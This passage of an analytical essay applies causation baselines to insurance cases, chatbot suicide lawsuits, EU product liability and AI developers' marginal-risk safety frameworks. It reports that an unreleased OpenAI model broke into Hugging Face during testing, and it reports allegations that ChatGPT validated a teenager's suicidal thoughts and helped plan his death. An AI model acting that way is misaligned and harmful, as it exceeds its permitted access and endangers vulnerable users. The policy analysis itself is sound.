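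The same argument would work for a restaurant in any other town, so no local group of cases would count as a cause of the lockdown, even though the cases together plainly caused it. The judges compared this with 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, yet it seems natural to say that each person helped to cause the fall. Each push also counts as a cause under the NESS test, because each person belongs to a group just large enough to push the bus over.

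The court therefore treated every case that occurred by the date of a government measure as an equally effective cause of it. A restaurant needed to show only that at least one case had occurred within 25 miles of it by then. The insurers had also suggested weighing the local cases against all the others, which would always have made the others the dominant cause. The court rejected this as unworkable and unreasonable.

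The UK Supreme Court relied on what the parties to such a contract would have meant. A notifiable disease can easily spread further than 25 miles, and the court said that letting cases outside that radius cancel the cover would defeat the commercial purpose of the clause. Because the contract set the limit at 25 miles, a restaurant with one case 24 miles away could have a valid claim, while one whose nearest case was 26 miles away could not.

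### What would the restaurant have earned?

The insurers also disputed the amount. Most of the policies had a "trends clause" for calculating the loss. It adjusted the previous year's results for trends and other circumstances to estimate what the business would have earned if the insured event had not happened. The insurers wanted to adjust for the pandemic.

Suppose a restaurant took £100,000 in April 2019 and nothing in April 2020. Customers had begun to stay away before the lockdown, so without the closure order it would have taken £70,000 in April 2020. These figures ignore the costs it saved by closing.

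| What the calculation removes | Takings in the hypothetical April 2020 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the local cases | £0 | £0 |
| Only the restaurant's closure | £70,000 | £70,000 |
| The whole pandemic and its effects | £100,000 | £100,000 |

The UK Supreme Court chose the last row. It removed from the hypothetical world both the insured event and everything else that arose from "the same underlying or originating cause", which here meant COVID-19. The lower court had been willing to deduct a fall in turnover that began before the cover was triggered, as in the second row. The Supreme Court allowed adjustments only for circumstances unconnected with the pandemic. If roadworks would have cost the restaurant £10,000 that April anyway, the insurer could still deduct that sum and pay £90,000.

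Using this baseline requires separating the pandemic's effects from everything else, which is easy for a lockdown but harder for a rival restaurant that opened because rents had fallen. A narrower baseline would avoid that problem, but it would let the insurer deduct most of the pandemic's damage from the payout.

### A hotel in a ruined city

The insurers' best precedent concerned a New Orleans hotel that Hurricanes Katrina and Rita damaged in the autumn of 2005. The hotel closed for September and October. Pinsent Masons' *Orient-Express Hotels Limited v Assicurazioni Generali Spa (UK)* describes the surrounding area as effectively shut down until the beginning of October. The hotel's policy covered business interruption resulting from damage to the hotel. The insurer argued that even an undamaged hotel would have had no guests in the devastated city, so the damage to the building had cost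 the hotel nothing. Three arbitrators agreed, and so did the High Court in 2010.

This is the two campers' problem again. IISTL's *No Joy for Insurers* (2021) explains that the damage to the hotel and the damage to the city were each enough to cause the loss, so neither passed the but-for test. Fenchurch Law, a firm that represents policyholders, points out the perverse result: the worse the disaster, the less the insurer had to pay. If the hurricanes had wrecked only the hotel, it would have lost guests because of its own damage, and the claim would have succeeded.

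In the pandemic case the UK Supreme Court overruled that decision. Both kinds of damage came from the hurricanes, so the court would have removed both the damage to the hotel and the hurricanes' effects on the city from the hypothetical world. Two of the judges had helped decide the earlier case, Lord Leggatt as one of the arbitrators and Lord Hamblen on appeal. According to Morgan Lewis' *Orient Express Overturned* (2021), they now thought their decisions had been wrong "on mature and considered reflection". The FCA expects the change to make such policies more likely to pay out after storms and floods that damage a wide area.

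The exception in *Kingston* does not help the insurer, even though a hurricane is as natural as lightning. That exception protects a wrongdoer from paying for what nature would have done anyway. An insurer has done nothing wrong and owes money because it sold protection against damage, including storm damage. The hypothetical world has to fit what the parties agreed the insurance was for.

### Conversations with a chatbot

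Families have begun asking courts to decide whether a chatbot caused a death by suicide. Causation is harder to establish in these cases than in the case of the merged fires, because the effect of fire on a wooden building is well understood, while nobody knows a set of conditions sufficient for a suicide.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death, and that this was a predictable result of how OpenAI had designed it. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. It also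 argued that any harm resulted from his misuse of the product, in breach of its terms.

These points support different defences. His earlier risk factors are relevant to whether he would have died anyway. The claim about misuse is that he was responsible for the harm, even if he would have lived without ChatGPT. American courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions that include cases where the defendant's conduct made the impulse uncontrollable.

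The evidence of earlier risk is relevant but can't settle the first question. That risk makes death more likely in every comparison world, including the one without ChatGPT, but most people who have suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide. A jury would need to know which world to imagine and what would probably have happened to this boy in those months. The Raines' complaint is about the design, so the natural comparison is with a safer version of ChatGPT, perhaps one that ended such conversations or alerted somebody. A chatbot that got him help might have left him safer than no chatbot at all, so this baseline can make the defective version look more harmful than a baseline without ChatGPT would.

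California's standard jury instruction calls a cause a "substantial factor", but adds that conduct doesn't qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it. Courts leave out that addition in cases like the merged fires. So a company that persuades a jury the death would have happened anyway will usually win outright. It might argue that the user would have found the same encouragement on another website. This substitution argument requires evidence of what the user would have found there and how they would have responded. The other site also isn't comparable to a second fire, because the NESS test counts only conditions that actually existed.

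In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbot to seem like a real person, that her son had become dependent on it, and that he exchanged messages with it moments before he died. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go forward, but at that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

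Under a California law in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still offer evidence that the system didn't cause the harm, or that somebody else shared the blame.

### Who has to prove what would have happened

When nobody can be sure what would have happened, the result often depends on who has to prove it. In *Kingston*, even if lightning had started the other fire, the railway would have lost unless it could prove that. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, includes a similar shift in the burden of proof and makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product.

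Injured people must normally prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But if a court finds a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. Suppose a faulty AI system recommends too much insulin, and a patient who uses it collapses with low blood sugar. The patient doesn't have to prove that the collapse wouldn't have happened with a working system. The manufacturer has to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the patient ignored the recommendation and took the usual dose.

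A second presumption applies when a product is so complex that proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult, for example because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant then need only show that the defect or link is likely. The court must presume it, and the manufacturer can again try to rebut the presumption.

The first presumption would help less in a case like the Raines'. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, but a company could dispute whether a suicide is typically consistent with a particular design flaw. Families would probably have to rely on the second presumption and show that the link was likely, which still requires some account of what would have happened with a safer chatbot.

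The directive treats other causes much as *Kingston* and *Baker* did. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the damage, though a court may reduce it if the injured person was partly at fault. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, which has no such presumptions.

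## Releasing an AI model when rivals offer the same capability

A company sued over its chatbot may argue that the user would have found the same encouragement elsewhere. Developers can make a similar argument before releasing a model by judging its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, existing models and expert help. A model that explains how to pick a lock has low marginal risk if hundreds of videos already show how.

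Researchers developed the idea in a debate about open models. Developers of these models publish the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing what such a release adds. For an open model that can write scam emails, an assessor would describe the threat, estimate how much fraud criminals already commit without open models, and list existing defences such as spam filters. The assessor would then look for evidence of extra fraud, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

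Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was not enough to establish how much open models add to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They said that part of the disagreement arose because studies covered different steps and made different assumptions.

According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a policy brief by some of the same researchers suggested comparing open models with either closed models or older technology. The two baselines can give different results. Suppose a closed model writes scams as well as the open one, but refuses half of the criminals who ask. Compared with older technology, the open model is responsible for all the scams it makes possible, but compared with the closed model, it is responsible only for those the closed model would have refused to write.

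### What the control group can use

A randomised trial can measure part of marginal risk directly, because its control group is the baseline. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together modelled a workflow with both beneficial and harmful uses. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use ordinary internet resources and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

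Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In a pooled analysis added later, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial found no large benefit, but nine successes are too few to rule out a doubling. The models tested are also now well over a year old.

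The answer depends on what the control group can use. The following success rates are invented.

| What the control group can use | Control group | Group with the new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Web search and last year's model | 22% | 25% | 3 points |

Both results can be correct, because the first row measures what AI models have added in total and the second measures what this release would add. The 77 people who had AI in 2025 could almost serve as the control group for the second kind of trial, because they used what are now last year's models.

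But the second row depends on last year's model staying available. If it is a closed model from the same company, the company could withdraw it. Treating it as fixed would be like including the operation of the Columbia dams in the baseline when the agencies could still choose how to run them.

A group with only web search is also getting harder to assemble. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on the participants' laptops and on the network, but four people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Anyone in the control group who has studied with a chatbot for years still has what they learned from it.

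### Two baselines in each company's rules

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. Each framework measures at least some dangerous capabilities against the world as it was at an earlier date, but lets the company consider rivals' current models when deciding how to respond.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts a model in its High category for biology if it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures misuse "relative to a baseline without generative AI". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if it could replace a scarce expert whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, for example in a world with only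 the best AI models of 2023. A model can meet any of these thresholds even if last year's model was nearly as capable.

| Company | Older world used for the threshold | What a rival's model can affect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 (biology) | How strong the safeguards must be |
| Google DeepMind | No generative AI (misuse) | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and how well to protect the weights |
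| Anthropic | Best models of 2023 (new chemical and biological weapons) | Whether to go ahead when the industry as a whole poses a high risk |

OpenAI sets the most explicit conditions for relaxing its own requirements in response to a rival. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks.

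The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than a careless rival is easy to meet. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could drop to 21% and still meet it. The condition about overall risk therefore matters more, but it also depends on the baseline. If criminals can already get what they want from the rival, weaker safeguards at OpenAI may add very little risk.

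Google DeepMind can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to announce when it relies on such a comparison. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

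OpenAI's safety framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, had come close to the highest risk category for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that category.

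Anthropic also had to choose a baseline for how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI tools keep progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without them, but no faster than before. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this would not cross its threshold, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the past. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may continue without accelerating.

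### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't put those measures in place in time, it would pause. A footnote allowed an exception based on marginal risk. If a rival passed one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because doing so would add little to the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

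Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies only after a rival's release.

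Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also includes some promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that capability level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise requires a delay when an equally advanced rival lacks strong safety measures, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider delaying in other cases too.

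The policy limits how Anthropic can use marginal risk to justify its decisions. Anthropic must say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the justification, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must both approve the risk report.

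*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, raised the worry that others would use the change as an excuse. It also saw value in a company being honest about its constraints, since a promise the company would break under pressure protects nobody. The argument for continuing also depends on the company's own forecast of what rivals would do, and the company benefits if that forecast is pessimistic. Forest owners who sell carbon credits similarly benefit from predicting that a lot of forest would be cleared without the credits.

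### The European code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also compares models. Signatories normally have to arrange independent evaluations, but according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can skip these if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a similar exemption from publishing summaries of safety documents.

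To claim these exemptions, a developer must compare its model with one that has itself met the code's requirements, so a rival's dangerous model doesn't qualify. This is much safer than allowing comparison with any model on the market. The accepted level of risk could still rise over time if each approved model became the reference for the next and officials allowed a small increase each time.

### Five small steps

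Suppose three companies, A, B and C, release five models between them. Before each release, the developer tests what percentage of novices can complete a set of risky tasks with the new model. All three companies treat an increase of up to 5 percentage points as acceptable. With web search alone, 10% of novices succeed.

| Release | Success rate | Increase over the previous model | Increase over web search |
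|---|---|---|---|
| 1, by A | 13% | 3 points, passes | 3 points, passes |
| 2, by B | 16% | 3 points, passes | 6 points, fails |
| 3, by C | 19% | 3 points, passes | 9 points, fails |
| 4, by A | 22% | 3 points, passes | 12 points, fails |
| 5, by B | 25% | 3 points, passes | 15 points, fails |

Each release passes when the developer compares it with the model before it, but together the releases raise the success rate by 15 points, three times the limit. The salmon could disappear in the same way, through a series of small losses. Here, no single company is responsible for most of the increase, since A and B each added 6 points and C added 3. Even a running total for each company would therefore understate the increase.

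A fixed baseline reveals the drift at the second release, but it doesn't show what B would achieve by withholding the fifth model. B's test would show an increase of 15 points over web search, but withholding the model would prevent only 3 of those points, because the fourth model would still be available. To lower the rate further, someone would have to withdraw earlier models or strengthen their safeguards, and neither is possible for models whose weights are public. A developer therefore needs the fixed baseline to see whether the total risk has become too high, and the current baseline to see what its own decision can change.

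### When rivals are in each other's baseline

The case for using marginal risk is strongest when a rival's model is just as capable, has no safeguards and is free to download. Refusing to release a second such model would then prevent very little misuse. By refusing, the developer could also lose the income and access to advanced models that it uses for safety research, and some of its influence over regulation. These losses matter, but they are separate from how much misuse the model would enable. A developer could be right that its release adds almost no risk and still overestimate how much good its influence does.

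Releasing a model can still add risk when rivals offer the same capability. Suppose each company's safeguards stop 90% of would-be attackers, and an attacker who fails with one model can try the next. If the safeguards fail independently, 10% of attackers succeed when there is one model, 19% when there are two and 41% when there are five. The fifth model is no more dangerous than the others, but it raises the success rate by nearly 7 points because it gives attackers another chance. If the same attacks worked on every model, the extra models would not raise the success rate. The developer therefore has to find out how much its safeguards and its rivals' fail against the same attacks.

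If a rival would release the same capability six months later, refusing to release it gives people six months to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences. A comparison made a year after the release would miss this benefit, just as one made long after people restarted an AI would show two nearly identical worlds.

The main objection is that each developer's release is part of the others' baseline. Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model that would raise the novices' success rate from 10% to 25%, and releasing both would raise it no further. Each expects the other to release, so each calculates that its own model adds nothing. Both release, and the rate rises by 15 points even though each correctly predicted the other's release. Neither release passes the but-for test, as with the two fires that merged and burned down the cabin.

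Unlike the fires, the companies can respond to each other. If each would hold back as long as the other did, they could keep the rate at 10%, but each would need good evidence of the other's plans. Anthropic's conditional promises are a step in this direction, though Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. A public clause that lets a company loosen its safeguards after a rival's release could also make things worse by giving the rival less reason to expect restraint.

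Anthropic and Google DeepMind both acknowledge that one company can't solve this alone. Google DeepMind writes that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must justify their systems' safety and whether their arguments are good enough. A regulator with authority over both A and B could compare releasing both models with releasing neither. That comparison would count the full 15 points.
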